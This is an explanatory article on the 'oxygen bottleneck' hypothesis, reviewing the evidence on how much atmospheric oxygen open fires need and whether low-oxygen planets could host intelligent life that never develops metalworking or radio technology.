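# The oxygen bottleneck: whether technological species need an atmosphere in which fires can burn

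## Before 2023: oxygen, complex life and the missing civilizations

The oxygen bottleneck is the claim that an intelligent species cannot develop advanced technology on a planet whose air holds too little oxygen for open fires. Two astrophysicists, Amedeo Balbi in Rome and Adam Frank in Rochester, New York, proposed it in a paper posted in 2023 and published in *Nature Astronomy* in 2024. Balbi and Frank (2023) set the limit at about 18% oxygen, compared with 21% in Earth's air today. Animals can live on less, so a planet could have a rich biosphere, and perhaps even toolmakers, without having furnaces.

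### The missing civilizations

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was, meaning visitors from other stars. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), which Frank co-authored, gives the time slow ships would need to cross the Galaxy as about 100 million years, and the Galaxy's age as about 10 billion. That leaves time for a hundred crossings, yet nobody has found a trace of a visit. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later developed Fermi's question into a formal argument, now known as the Fermi paradox.

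Mills and colleagues distinguish this from the "Great Silence", the failure of astronomers to detect signs of technology elsewhere in the Galaxy. Most writers do not separate the two, and Balbi and Frank use "Fermi paradox" for the lack of evidence in general. The distinction matters because, according to Mills and colleagues, most researchers who search for these signs do not find the silence puzzling, since they have covered so little of the search space. Anyone who agrees with those researchers has less need of an oxygen bottleneck, or any other explanation, to account for the silence.

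The expectation that there should be something to find usually comes from the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake devised as a rough estimate of the number $N$ of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

Here $R_*$ is the rate at which stars form, $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets around each such star. The factor $f_l$ is the fraction of those planets on which life arises, $f_i$ is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence arises, and $f_c$ is the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which detectable technology arises. $L$ is the time for which that technology stays detectable. Because the factors multiply, an $f_c$ of one in a thousand makes $N$ a thousand times smaller than it would be if $f_c$ were 1, whatever the other factors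 are.

Balbi and Frank put the bottleneck in $f_c$. But intelligent animals presumably need a good deal of oxygen themselves, and $f_i$ already excludes planets with too little for them. Oxygen can therefore lower $f_c$ only to the extent that fire needs more of it than intelligent animals do.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that if the Galaxy really is empty of spreading civilizations, at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that settles the stars must be very improbable. He called the improbable step or steps the Great Filter. He listed nine steps in all, eight of which lie in Earth's past. The ninth is an explosive colonization of nearly every star system.

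Where the filter sits matters to us because at least one step must be very improbable. If the early steps are easy, the filter must come late, perhaps as a war or some other catastrophe that destroys technological species before they spread. If an early step is nearly impossible, humanity has already been lucky enough to get past it. Mills and colleagues point out that, on this reasoning, discovering ancient life on Mars would be bad news, since it would rule out many early candidates and make a filter in our future more likely. Finding that other bodies in the Solar System have always been sterile would make a future filter less likely.

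If there is an oxygen bottleneck, humans have already passed it. They evolved in air that supports fire and have smelted metal for thousands of years. If a lack of oxygen keeps life on most inhabited planets from developing technology, that would explain why we have detected no other civilizations, and it would not imply a threat to people on Earth.

### What "21% oxygen" means

Oxygen fraction and oxygen partial pressure are easy to confuse. The oxygen fraction is the share of the air's molecules that are oxygen, which Catling and Zahnle (2003), in *Evolution of Atmospheric Oxygen*, give as 20.95% by volume. The oxygen partial pressure is that fraction multiplied by the total pressure of the air, or about 0.21 atmospheres at sea level. At an altitude of roughly 5,500 metres, the total pressure is half as great, so the oxygen partial pressure is about 0.105 atmospheres, but the oxygen fraction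 is still 21%.

A planet can also have a lower oxygen fraction than Earth but the same oxygen partial pressure. With twice Earth's air pressure and an oxygen fraction of only 10.5%, its oxygen partial pressure would be 0.21 atmospheres, the same as at sea level on Earth. Balbi and Frank write their limit with the symbol for partial pressure but express it as a percentage. The two measures are interchangeable at a total pressure of one atmosphere, where 18% oxygen means 0.18 atmospheres of oxygen, but not on a planet with thicker or thinner air.

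### Where the oxygen comes from

Oxygen is too reactive to stay in an atmosphere unless something keeps replacing it. On Earth that something is photosynthesis. Plants, algae and cyanobacteria use sunlight to build organic matter out of carbon dioxide and water, and they release oxygen as waste:

$$\mathrm{CO_2 + H_2O \rightarrow CH_2O + O_2}$$

($\mathrm{CH_2O}$ stands for organic matter in general.) Photosynthesis by itself adds almost no oxygen to the air in the long run. When an organism breathes, or dies and rots, the reaction runs backwards and uses up the oxygen again. Oxygen builds up only when sediment buries some of the organic carbon before it decays. Each buried carbon atom leaves roughly one oxygen molecule in the air.

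Other losses reduce this gain. Volcanic gases react with oxygen, as do many minerals once weather exposes them. Oxygen builds up only when the gain exceeds the losses, so a planet can have plenty of photosynthesis and still have little oxygen in its atmosphere. Earth seems to have been such a planet for a while. Lyons, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History*, describe evidence that organisms were making oxygen long before it accumulated in the atmosphere.

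The balance of land and ocean probably matters too. *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets*, a recent review, suggests that planets covered entirely by ocean or entirely by land would have unproductive biospheres and therefore little oxygen, though it notes that oxygen losses are as uncertain as the supply. Balbi and Frank concede that these processes are hard to determine even for modern Earth, let alone for a planet around another star. Nobody yet knows what fraction of planets with life reach 18% oxygen.

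Geologists can offer only one history, Earth's. For nearly half of its existence, Earth had practically no free oxygen in its air. During the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, the oxygen fraction rose from less than one part per million to between 0.06% and 2%, according to the figures Balbi and Frank use. It then stayed low for well over a billion years. Mills and colleagues report that most estimates for this period put the minimum at 1 to 10% of the present level, which means an oxygen fraction of about 0.2 to 2%, though some go as low as 0.01%.

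The oxygen fraction rose again between about 750 and 520 million years ago, to well above 3%. It reached near-modern levels only by about 420 to 400 million years ago, during the Paleozoic Oxygenation Event. By then, 91% of Earth's history to date had passed. Mills and colleagues describe oxygen as holding near its modern value since then, while Balbi and Frank stress considerable fluctuations.

### How much oxygen animals need

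Breaking down food with oxygen yields about ten times as much energy as the alternatives, which is the main reason biologists connect oxygen with large, active bodies. Oxygen supply also limits body size because oxygen enters tissue by diffusion, which is slow over long distances. In a solid ball of living tissue with no circulation, the largest radius at which the centre still gets enough oxygen grows only with the square root of the oxygen level outside, so ten times the oxygen allows roughly three times the radius. A larger animal needs blood vessels or some equivalent.

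The planetary scientist David Catling and colleagues turned considerations of this kind into thresholds in a 2005 paper, *Why O2 Is Required by Complex Life on Habitable Planets*. Balbi and Frank take their biological limits largely from it:

- At an oxygen fraction of about 0.2%, complex single cells and small multicellular organisms are possible.
- At about 2%, an animal can reach the millimetre or so that it needs for a simple circulation.
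- At about 12%, animals can be as large as the smallest living mammals, around 3 centimetres. For this figure Balbi and Frank also cite a 2021 book by Manasvi Lingam and Avi Loeb.

The lower estimates are uncertain. Mills and colleagues put the minimum for animals at 0.1 to 1% of the present level, or 0.02 to 0.2% of the air, and call the oxygen requirement for the origin of animals "controversial and essentially unknown". Early animals may have overcome the diffusion limit by stirring the water with whip-like hairs on their surfaces. Some living animals, such as the parasite *Henneguya salminicola*, live without oxygen.

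This uncertainty does not weaken the case for a bottleneck, because the less oxygen animals need, the more planets could have animals but no fire. The upper end of animals' oxygen needs matters more, since intelligence seems to require a large brain and a body to carry it. Mills and colleagues estimate from the highest permanent human settlements that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen partial pressure, or about 0.11 to 0.12 atmospheres, which is close to the figure for small mammals. If every intelligent species needs about as much oxygen as a mammal, the bottleneck affects only planets with roughly 12% to 18% oxygen, a fairly narrow range. That range would be much wider if something like an octopus could become intelligent in poorly oxygenated water. Balbi and Frank think it conceivable that intelligence could evolve in water or with less oxygen than we have, but they have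 no example of a technological species that did.

### Works that came near the idea

Balbi and Frank write that, to their knowledge, the link between atmospheric oxygen and planet-wide technology "has not been addressed before". A few lines earlier, they say only that it had not received much attention. The weaker statement is safer, as some of the works they cite show.

The oldest is a 1968 article by the biologist F. W. Went, *The Size of Man*, quoted in Futility Closet's *Enlightenment* (2016). Went observed that a wood or coal fire radiates so much heat that it goes out unless it is fairly large. A human can sit beside such a fire and keep it supplied. An ant or a small rodent would have to stay too far away to benefit, and could not haul enough wood in any case. Fire would therefore be of no practical use even to intelligent ants. Catling and colleagues made a similar remark about size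 and technology in 2005. Combined with the thresholds above, these observations suggest that low oxygen would prevent technology by keeping animals too small to use fire. Balbi and Frank acknowledge this link but call it indirect. Their own argument concerns the air around the fire rather than the creature tending it, so it would apply to a species of any size.

The evolutionary biologist Olivia Judson came closer in *The Energy Expansions of Evolution* (2017). Judson divides the history of life into five stages, each with a new source of energy: geochemical reactions, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. Freie Universität Berlin, where Judson was a visiting scholar, summarized the work in *Evolution on Earth Took Place in 5 Stages* (2017), and that summary already contains most of the later argument. Fire needs both oxygen and fuel. Many technologies depend on it, from the birch glue Neanderthals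 used to fix axe heads to iron furnaces, the steam engine and synthetic fertilizer. A world with a different geology might never accumulate oxygen even if its organisms were producing it.

Judson's account differs in that a lack of fuel held fire back. According to Freie Universität Berlin's summary, there was nothing on land to burn until land plants appeared about 420 million years ago. The summary doesn't suggest that a planet might have forests, animals and some oxygen, but too little oxygen for fire. Balbi and Frank cite Judson for the view that complex life and intelligence need oxygen, not for anything about fire.

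The nearest precursor is partly Balbi's own work. Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, started from the observation that worlds with oceans and no land are probably far more common than worlds with both. Most of them would be icy bodies with a sea under the crust. On their rough figures there are about 100 potential ocean habitats per star and 0.01 potential land habitats, a ratio $\xi$ of one land habitat to 10,000 ocean ones. They then asked how likely it is that a technological species picked at random lives on land, if such species arise at the same rate $\lambda$ in both settings:

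$$P = \frac{\xi\,(1-e^{-\lambda t_L})}{\xi\,(1-e^{-\lambda t_L}) + (1-e^{-\lambda t_O})}$$

The times $t_L$ and $t_O$ are how long each kind of habitat stays suitable, which they took to be 10 billion and 1 billion years. If technology is very hard to evolve, $P$ is about $\xi\, t_L/t_O$, or one in a thousand. If it is nearly certain to evolve, $P$ is about $\xi$, or one in ten thousand. In both cases, humans look like a very unlikely result because they live on land.

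One possible solution is that technological species arise at least a thousand times more slowly in oceans. Lingam and colleagues offer several reasons why they might. Water is about 800 times denser than air, so moving through it takes far more energy, and even in pure water visibility doesn't extend much beyond 80 metres. They also write that many ocean worlds could lack fire because they have no fuel, oxidant or source of heat, and that its absence would pose "major hurdles" for technology. They add that hydrothermal vents, at over 400°C, or undersea lava, at over 1,000°C, might serve as substitutes.

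That is the central idea of the oxygen bottleneck. Lingam and colleagues published it before Balbi and Frank did, and the two papers share an author. The review of water and land on rocky planets cites both for the suggestion that technology may need near-modern oxygen. But Lingam and colleagues name the oxidant as one of three things that might be missing, in a discussion of life under water, and give no figure for how much of it a fire requires. When they discuss an oxygen threshold for technological species, they mean one for breathing, and they judge it hard to establish from Earth's record.

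Balbi and Frank's claim of priority is therefore too broad as worded, since others had already connected oxygen with fire and fire with technology. Their new contribution was to compare a measured oxygen limit for fire with the lower limits for animals. At oxygen levels between these limits, an intelligent species might live but never smelt metal. They took the limit for fire from laboratory work by researchers who wanted to find out when ancient forests could burn.

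## From the 1970s to 2022: measuring how much oxygen a fire needs

A fire keeps burning only if it heats fresh fuel fast enough to replace what it consumes. In a wood fire, heat first drives off moisture and then breaks the wood down into flammable vapours. These mix with air and react with oxygen, and part of the heat from that reaction returns to the wood and releases more vapour. The rest of the heat escapes with the hot gas or radiates away, and if too little returns to the wood, the fire goes out.

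Diluting the oxygen upsets this balance because the flame also has to heat the gas mixed with the oxygen. Today's air has about 3.8 molecules of other gas, almost all nitrogen, for every molecule of oxygen. At 15% oxygen there are 5.7, and at 10% there are 9. Each oxygen molecule still releases about the same heat, but that heat has to warm more nitrogen, so the flame is cooler. Combustion reactions slow steeply as the temperature falls, so a flame that is barely sustaining itself goes out after a small further dilution. This is why a given fire has a fairly sharp oxygen limit.

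### Burning paper, moss and peat

In the 1970s the British environmental scientist Andrew Watson burned paper in air with varying amounts of oxygen. *Increased fire activity under high atmospheric oxygen concentrations* (Vitali, Belcher and colleagues, 2022), which Watson co-authored, reports that dry paper would not ignite below 17% oxygen. Watson and his colleagues were then more interested in the upper limit. They argued in 1978 that at 25% oxygen, fires would be so frequent that forests could not grow back.

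Paper strips are convenient but represent forest fuels poorly. Wildman, Hickey and colleagues (2004), in *Burning of forest materials under late Paleozoic high atmospheric oxygen levels*, tested natural fuels instead. Material as moist as living plants did not sustain a fire at any oxygen level between 21% and 35%. Pine needles with more than 42% moisture failed to carry a fire even at 35% oxygen. An oxygen limit measured on dry fuel therefore applies only to fuel that burns easily, and damp wood may need far more oxygen or may not burn at all.

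Geologists had long used 12% oxygen as the lower limit. Claire Belcher and Jennifer McElwain, then at University College Dublin, thought this too low. In *New Limits for Combustion in Low Oxygen Redefine Paleoatmospheric Predictions* (2008), they describe burns at 20°C in a chamber that controlled temperature, humidity and the composition of the air. They varied the oxygen from 9% to 21%, tried ordinary and high carbon dioxide levels, and watched for combustion with a thermal camera. Gramling (2012) reports in *Trial by Fire* that the five fuels included paper, moss and the resinous wood of the Caribbean pine. Nothing ignited below 15% oxygen, and combustion was limited below 17%.

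According to the science journalist Sid Perkins, earlier tests had given 12% because some used unnaturally dry materials, such as paper, and others used small cabinets into which oxygen could leak. The leaks seem the better explanation, since Watson's dry paper needed 17% oxygen.

Belcher then turned to peat, which can smoulder for months. In smouldering, oxygen reacts directly with the hot surface of the fuel, and the fire spreads slowly without a flame. Belcher, Hadden and colleagues (2010), in *Fuelling the palaeoatmospheric oxygen debate*, exposed blocks of peat about 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres deep to 100 watts of electric heating for 30 minutes, with thermocouples inside to track the fire. Below 16% oxygen, the peat neither ignited nor carried a fire. At 18% and above, it smouldered for about four hours. They inferred that wildfires would have been frequent only when the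 air held more than 18% oxygen.

*The FIREOX Model and the Baseline Flammability of Earth's Ecosystems* (Belcher, Yearsley and colleagues) used peat burns to model how flammable the whole planet would be at a given oxygen fraction. Dry peat is among the most flammable natural plant materials, and the igniter was strong, so conditions favoured burning. Even so, the model has no fire below 16% oxygen and very little below 18.5%. Fire increases rapidly between 19% and 22%, and the curve levels off at about 23%, according to *A flammable planet* (Zalzal, 2018).

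Balbi and Frank rely on this work for their threshold. They give 16% oxygen as the lower limit for combustion, 18.5% as the level below which ignition is strongly inhibited, and 20% as the level above which ignition is certain. They say the fuel was paper, but the 16% and 18.5% figures come from peat. The error matters a little, because smouldering peat burns at a much lower temperature than a flaming wood fire, and metalworkers need high temperatures.

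Balbi and Frank also rely on an experiment that Biteau and colleagues published in 2010. It used a mixture that, like gunpowder, contained its own oxidizer and so could burn without oxygen from the air. When the surrounding oxygen fell below 18%, the amounts of carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide from the fire began to vary widely, which suggested that the mixture was now using only its own oxidizer. Balbi and Frank conclude that a fire in the open air needs about 18% oxygen both to start and to keep burning.

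That is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment in which the fuel kept burning. The result suggests that air contributes little to the burning of one unusual fuel below 18% oxygen. Dry natural fuels can still burn at 16% or 17%, though poorly. Balbi and Frank's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. They write that the controlled use of fire would be "problematic" below 18% and "probably not feasible at all" below 16%.

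### How far the limit can move

For fires in still air, most of these results fall between about 15% and 20% oxygen, and 18% is a reasonable working value. The limit varies even for a single fuel. Rasbash and Langford (1966), in *Burning of Wood in Atmospheres of Reduced Oxygen Concentration*, burned arrangements of wooden dowels in air diluted with nitrogen or carbon dioxide. The fires went out at oxygen levels from 13.2% to 19%, depending on the direction the flames were spreading. Dilution slowed horizontal spread much more than upward spread, presumably because a climbing flame heats the wood above it.

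A draught can move the limit much further. According to Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Limiting Oxygen Concentration and Supply Rate of Smoldering Propagation*, peat that needs 16% oxygen in still air can smoulder at 11% when air blows past it. They then forced gas upwards through dry peat in an insulated quartz tube 12 centimetres wide, sealed so that no other oxygen could get in. The fire spread even at 2% oxygen, provided the gas moved faster than about 12.5 millimetres per second. They fitted the minimum speed, in millimetres per second, with the formula

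$$U_{\min} = \frac{0.06}{X - 0.015}$$

where $X$ is the oxygen fraction written as a decimal. At 21% oxygen a flow of 0.3 millimetres per second is enough, and at 10% the fire needs 0.7. The required speed grows without limit as the oxygen fraction approaches 1.5%.

A faster gas flow makes up for a lower oxygen concentration, but the extra gas also carries heat away. The fire needed about 0.08 grams of oxygen per square metre per second when the gas was above 10% oxygen, and about 0.25 grams at 2%.

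These fires show that the 16% limit for peat applies to fires that have to draw in their own air. They were flameless and burned in an insulated tube, however, so they don't show that anyone could run a furnace at 2% oxygen. Nor do they change Balbi and Frank's threshold, which is for open-air combustion, defined as burning that keeps itself going without special equipment. But a species that learned to blow on embers might manage with somewhat less than 18%.

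### Charcoal and the air of the dinosaurs

Belcher and McElwain wanted to know how much oxygen ancient air contained. Fossil charcoal shows that vegetation burned, so the air must have held enough oxygen for fire. Several models had put oxygen at only 10 to 12% for long stretches of the Mesozoic, the era from about 252 to 66 million years ago, and some researchers had suggested that low oxygen drove mass extinctions. But rocks from the same times contain charcoal, and the burns in Dublin made it very unlikely that fires could burn in air with so little oxygen, so the models were very probably wrong.

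Many of the low estimates came from a method called isotope mass balance, which infers past oxygen production from the carbon in limestone. Photosynthesis favours the lighter isotope of carbon, so organic matter is about 27 parts per thousand lighter than the carbon dissolved in seawater. When sediments bury more organic matter, the carbon left in the sea becomes heavier, and so does the limestone that forms there. The share $f$ of buried carbon that is organic is then roughly

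$$f = \frac{\delta_{\text{limestone}} - \delta_{\text{input}}}{27}$$

Here $\delta$ measures how heavy the carbon is, in parts per thousand relative to a standard, and the input is the carbon that volcanoes and weathering supply. If the input is −5 and the limestone is +1, then $f$ is 6/27, or 22%. If the limestone is +2, $f$ is 26%. An increase of one part per thousand in the limestone therefore raises organic burial, and the oxygen it leaves behind, by a sixth. Over millions of years, that can greatly change the estimate of atmospheric oxygen.

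The geochemist Benjamin Mills (not the Mills of the hard-steps reassessment), Belcher and Timothy Lenton rechecked the method in *A modeling case for high atmospheric oxygen concentrations during the Mesozoic* (2016). They confirmed that its results were highly sensitive to the limestone values. More recent compilations of those values gave significantly higher oxygen predictions, which roughly agreed with other kinds of model. They concluded that no model now supported low oxygen at any time in the past 200 million years.

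This undermines one of Balbi and Frank's examples. They suggest that fires may have stopped completely for a few tens of millions of years around 180 to 200 million years ago, so that a toolmaking species living then could not have cast metal. They cite an oxygen reconstruction that Falkowski and colleagues published in 2005, before the Dublin burns and the revised models.

Charcoal, however, suggests that fires did burn in the Jurassic. Gramling reports Belcher's objection that there were wildfires around 190 million years ago, when some models put oxygen at 10%. Zalzal describes a study of Jurassic ocean sediments in which Sarah Baker and colleagues found that wildfire increased about 180 million years ago. Belcher and colleagues rate the flammability of the Jurassic as intermediate. The researchers whose burns Balbi and Frank used for their threshold are therefore among those who argue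 against a fireless Jurassic.

Two other periods are better candidates for a time without fire. In Belcher and colleagues' model, fire was "surprisingly low to lacking" between 250 and 240 million years ago. Charcoal is also rare in rocks from the Middle Devonian, more than 380 million years ago. *The impact of fire on the Late Paleozoic Earth system* (Glasspool, Scott and colleagues, 2015) links this gap to low oxygen, since the first forests were already growing. But *Evolution of Atmospheric O2 Through the Phanerozoic, Revisited* (Mills, Krause and colleagues, 2023) cautions that charcoal could also be sparse in both periods because conditions were poor for preserving it. Nobody has shown that fire stopped everywhere in either period.

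### When Earth first passed 18%

The oldest charcoal is about 420 to 430 million years old. It shows that oxygen had reached roughly 15 or 16% by then, but not that it had reached 18%. Estimates of when oxygen reached 18% differ by about 50 million years.

The earliest date comes from Alex Krause, a biogeochemical modeller whom Cooper and Ferrell (2024) interviewed in *The Oxygen Bottleneck* about Balbi and Frank's argument. In Krause's modelling, oxygen reached 18% between 423 and 420 million years ago. Krause mentioned some data that hint at 480 million years ago but was not convinced by them. The 2023 review by Mills and colleagues, which Krause co-authored, is less specific. Its estimates are about 5 to 10% oxygen in the Cambrian, which ended some 487 million years ago, rising in pulses to about 15 to 20% in the Devonian, between roughly 419 and 359 million years ago.

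Glasspool and colleagues favour a later date. They estimate oxygen from the amount of charcoal in coal, and on their curve oxygen rises steeply only in the last 20 million years of the Devonian, and probably in the last 10 to 15 million. Their method could date the rise too late if early vegetation was too sparse to burn often. They note that the first land plants grew in patches near water and could not have supported extensive fires.

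The disagreement matters to geologists, but much less to the bottleneck argument, since fifty million years is only about 1% of Earth's history.

### Fraction or partial pressure

All these experiments report oxygen as a percentage of the gas, but Balbi and Frank's notation leaves it unclear whether their 18% is a fraction or a partial pressure. Quaoar (2024) asked which they meant in *Oxygen bottleneck and fire ignition*, a thread on a Mars-settlement forum, while writing a novel about a planet without fire and needing to choose its atmosphere. The thread includes two test cases.

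Fires burn on a mountain 5,000 metres high, where the air is still 21% oxygen but the oxygen partial pressure is only about 0.11 atmospheres. If fire needed an oxygen partial pressure of at least 0.18 atmospheres, nobody could light one in the open above about 1,300 metres, yet people cook over fires in Mexico City, at 2,240 metres.

Fires on the Tibetan Plateau are another example. Mills and colleagues note in their review that people live there permanently at around 4,500 metres, where the oxygen partial pressure equals that of sea-level air with 12.5% oxygen. Tibetan herders cook over dung fires, although nothing ignited in the Dublin chamber when the air contained 12.5% oxygen.

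Nitrogen explains the difference. Mountain air has less oxygen in each litre but proportionally less nitrogen too, so each oxygen molecule still comes with about 3.8 other molecules and the flame stays nearly as hot. In tests on acrylic plastic, lowering the pressure of ordinary air at first shortened the time to ignition. Further reductions lengthened it again, until the plastic would not ignite at all. Qin and colleagues cite a minimum total pressure of 10 to 20 kilopascals (0.1 to 0.2 atmospheres) for smouldering, and a similar one for flames. In ordinary air, that corresponds to an oxygen partial pressure of only 0.02 to 0.04 atmospheres.

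Quaoar's other case is a planet with a total pressure of 3 atmospheres and 7% oxygen. Its oxygen partial pressure is 0.21 atmospheres, the same as at sea level on Earth, so a human could get enough oxygen there. But the air has about 13 other molecules for each oxygen molecule, 3.5 times as many as on Earth, and the extra nitrogen hinders fire by absorbing heat. Quaoar suspected that the nitrogen would compete with oxygen to collide with the wood, which isn't quite right, because the number of oxygen molecules striking the wood each second depends on their partial pressure and would be much the same as on Earth. A wood fire would very probably fail, though denser gas also speeds up reactions, so the minimum oxygen percentage for fire may be somewhat lower at 3 atmospheres than at 1.

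Fire engineers use this effect in some warehouses and computer rooms, where systems add nitrogen until the air contains only about 15% oxygen. Staff can still work inside, because the oxygen partial pressure is the same as at an altitude of about 2,700 metres. A campfire burns normally at that altitude, but in these rooms the added nitrogen prevents most fires from starting.

How much oxygen a fire needs also depends on which gas the oxygen is mixed with. Carbon dioxide absorbs more heat per molecule than nitrogen, so it smothers a fire more effectively. Methane, for example, stops burning at about 12% oxygen in nitrogen, but at about 14.5% in carbon dioxide. A fire would therefore need more oxygen on a planet whose air was mostly carbon dioxide than on one with air like ours.

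So the 18% is best read as an oxygen fraction, for air that is otherwise mainly nitrogen and at a total pressure not too far from Earth's. But breathing depends on oxygen's partial pressure, so the bottleneck changes with total pressure, an effect Balbi and Frank do not discuss. Suppose an intelligent animal needs 0.12 atmospheres of oxygen, about the human minimum, and fire needs a fraction of 18%. At Earth's pressure, the fireless range is again 12% to 18%. At 3 atmospheres, the animal needs only 4% oxygen, so the range runs from 4% to nearly 18%. At two-thirds of an atmosphere, 0.12 atmospheres of oxygen is 18% of the air, and the range disappears. In thinner air, fire could burn wherever an animal with our oxygen needs could breathe.

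## 2023 and 2024: Balbi and Frank's argument from fire to radio telescopes

The 18% limit is one step in a longer argument. Balbi and Frank do not number their steps, but they rely on five premises:

1. To build technology that we could detect from another star system, a species needs worked metal.
2. Working metal takes high temperatures.
3. A young species can reach those temperatures only by burning biomass in the open air.
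4. Burning in the open air takes about 18% oxygen.
5. Intelligence can evolve with less oxygen than that.

If all five are true, a planet with 15% oxygen could have intelligent inhabitants who never build anything we could detect from Earth. The burning experiments support only premise 4. Premise 3 is the most doubtful, and Balbi and Frank are more careful about it in the paper than Frank is in some of his public statements. In the University of Rochester's *Is oxygen the cosmic key to alien technology?*, Frank says that without a ready source of fire "you're never going to develop higher technology". In the paper, he and Balbi accept that other sources of heat are feasible in principle, and call the lack of combustion a "manifest hindrance".

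### Metal and detectable technology

Balbi and Frank use radio as their test of advanced technology, which makes the first premise hard to deny. Antennas and cables need good electrical conductors, and nearly all of those are metals.

The test follows a convention among people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that a committee on terminology redefined "intelligence" for this purpose in 2018 as the capacity to engineer technology that astronomers could detect, and objects that this leaves out everything minds produce before they invent radio. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't apply to Balbi and Frank's argument, because they accept that a species without fire might communicate and use tools, and claim only that we would not detect it.

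Astronomers could also look for signs other than radio. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) considers ten scenarios for Earth's future, seven of which include industrial air pollution. It covers signs such as the refrigerant CFC-11 and sodium light from street lamps. Any species that makes refrigerants or electric lamps presumably works metal already, so Balbi and Frank's argument applies to these signs too.

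The historical evidence for it is weaker than Balbi and Frank suggest. They write that all early complex civilizations relied on worked metals such as copper and tin. *Blowpipes and their metalworking applications* (Meanwell, Paris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in Mesoamerica began making metal objects by about AD 600. By then they had been building cities and writing for centuries. Even at Mayapán, a Maya capital from about 1100 to 1450, 482 of the 559 metal objects archaeologists have recovered are small copper bells. Complex societies can evidently do without metal tools, though every radio built so far has contained metal.

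### How hot a smith's fire must be

Some copper occurs naturally as metal, and people can hammer it into shape cold. But hammering makes it brittle, and Cooper and Ferrell describe how smiths soften it again by heating it, a process called annealing. Fire was therefore useful to metalworkers even before they learned to smelt metal from ore.

Casting takes much more heat. Balbi and Frank give copper's melting point as 1,083°C and iron's as 1,535°C. For bronze, an alloy of copper and tin, they give a range of 750 to 900°C and attribute it to tin ore of 5 to 30% purity. These figures make more sense as the tin content and melting range of the bronze, since pure tin melts at only 232°C.

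They then say that the metallurgy behind modern industry depended on heating metals until they turned liquid. For early iron this is wrong. Smelters packed iron ore and charcoal into a clay furnace and blew in air. The burning charcoal supplied heat, and it also supplied carbon monoxide, which pulled the oxygen out of the ore:

$$\mathrm{Fe_2O_3 + 3\,CO \rightarrow 2\,Fe + 3\,CO_2}$$

Jung, Kwon and Cho (2022), in *Smithing Processes Based on Hammer Scale*, note that this can happen at temperatures as low as 800°C. Smelters needed higher temperatures, about 1,150 to 1,350°C, to separate the iron from the rocky impurities in the ore, which melted into slag. The iron stayed solid and collected in a spongy lump called a bloom, which smiths reheated and hammered to remove the remaining slag.

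Steel did not require molten iron either. According to *Earliest evidence for systematic use of ultrahigh carbon steel*, bloom furnaces could produce every alloy of iron and carbon, depending on how smelters managed the ore, fuel and air. *In-situ observation of ancient co-fusion steelmaking process based on HT-CLSM* recreates a Chinese method of making steel from wrought and cast iron. The maximum temperature in the recreation was 1,200°C because the original craftsmen used charcoal in small furnaces.

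So a species could start an iron age at about 1,200°C, more than 300 degrees below the figure that Balbi and Frank use. Premise 2 still holds, because 1,200°C is far hotter than anything most animals encounter. The chemistry also makes fire harder to replace, because a species with another source of heat would still need charcoal, or something like it, to turn iron ore into iron.

Balbi and Frank list several later uses of combustion: firing bricks, making nitrogen fertilizer at 450°C, refining oil at 370°C and launching rockets. These uses add little to the case for a bottleneck. Builders can use sun-dried bricks, and a society with electricity can heat a fertilizer plant or a refinery without a flame. Rockets carry their own oxidizer, usually liquid oxygen, which manufacturers can distil from air with much less than 18% oxygen. If a lack of oxygen stops a species, it does so long before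 the species needs any of these technologies, when it first tries to run a furnace.

### Oxidizers other than oxygen

Combustion needs a fuel and an oxidizer, a substance that takes electrons from the fuel. Fluorine and chlorine can replace oxygen as the oxidizer, and fluorine reacts so energetically that engineers have proposed it for high-performance rockets.

Balbi and Frank argue that fluorine and chlorine are less abundant in the universe than oxygen and too reactive to build up in an atmosphere. Fluorine explodes easily, and chlorine in water forms compounds that destroy organic molecules. In Big Think's *The “oxygen bottleneck” may leave aliens stuck with primitive technology*, Frank adds that such elements tend to corrode everything they touch.

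Oxygen is unusual in that it releases a great deal of heat once a fire is going, but reacts with wood so slowly at ordinary temperatures that a tree can stand in it for centuries. In an atmosphere rich in fluorine, any wood like ours would burn before anyone could gather it. Balbi and Frank acknowledge that some researchers have argued for fluorine-based life, but restrict their own claim to planets broadly like Earth.

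Balbi and Frank dismiss nitrous oxide, like the other two, because it reacts explosively and is hard to control. That objection is less convincing here, since nitrous oxide is fairly inert at room temperature. The bigger problem is supply. Microbes on Earth constantly produce nitrous oxide, but sunlight destroys it in the upper atmosphere, and the air contains only about a third of a part per million. The level would have to be hundreds of thousands of times higher to support a fire.

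An oxidizer could also be a solid. Saltpetre, the oxidizer in gunpowder, forms naturally in some soils and caves, and charcoal mixed with it will burn in air with very little oxygen. But charcoal needs nearly seven times its own weight of saltpetre to burn completely:

$$\mathrm{4\,KNO_3 + 5\,C \rightarrow 2\,K_2CO_3 + 3\,CO_2 + 2\,N_2}$$

Smelters use roughly as much charcoal as ore, so smelting a tonne of ore would take several tonnes of saltpetre. A species might discover fire this way, but saltpetre could hardly supply an industry.

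### Heat sources other than fire

Balbi and Frank mention focused starlight, geothermal heat and natural nuclear reactors as ways a species might get heat without burning anything. They respond to all three by arguing that biomass is available across the planet, keeps burning by itself, and is easy to carry and master.

Focused sunlight can get hot enough, since modern solar furnaces exceed 3,000°C, but collecting enough heat takes a large mirror. In full sun, a perfect mirror of one square metre collects about a kilowatt, as much as a charcoal fire releases when it burns one kilogram in nine hours. Matching a furnace that burns a kilogram every ten minutes would take more than 50 square metres of mirror. Good mirrors are made of metal or coated glass, and both are made using fire.

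Natural nuclear reactors are unlikely to be a useful source of heat for smelting. The only known ones ran about two billion years ago in what is now Gabon, and at a few hundred degrees they were too cool. They depended on uranium-235, and so much of it has since decayed that no natural deposit on Earth could start a reaction today.

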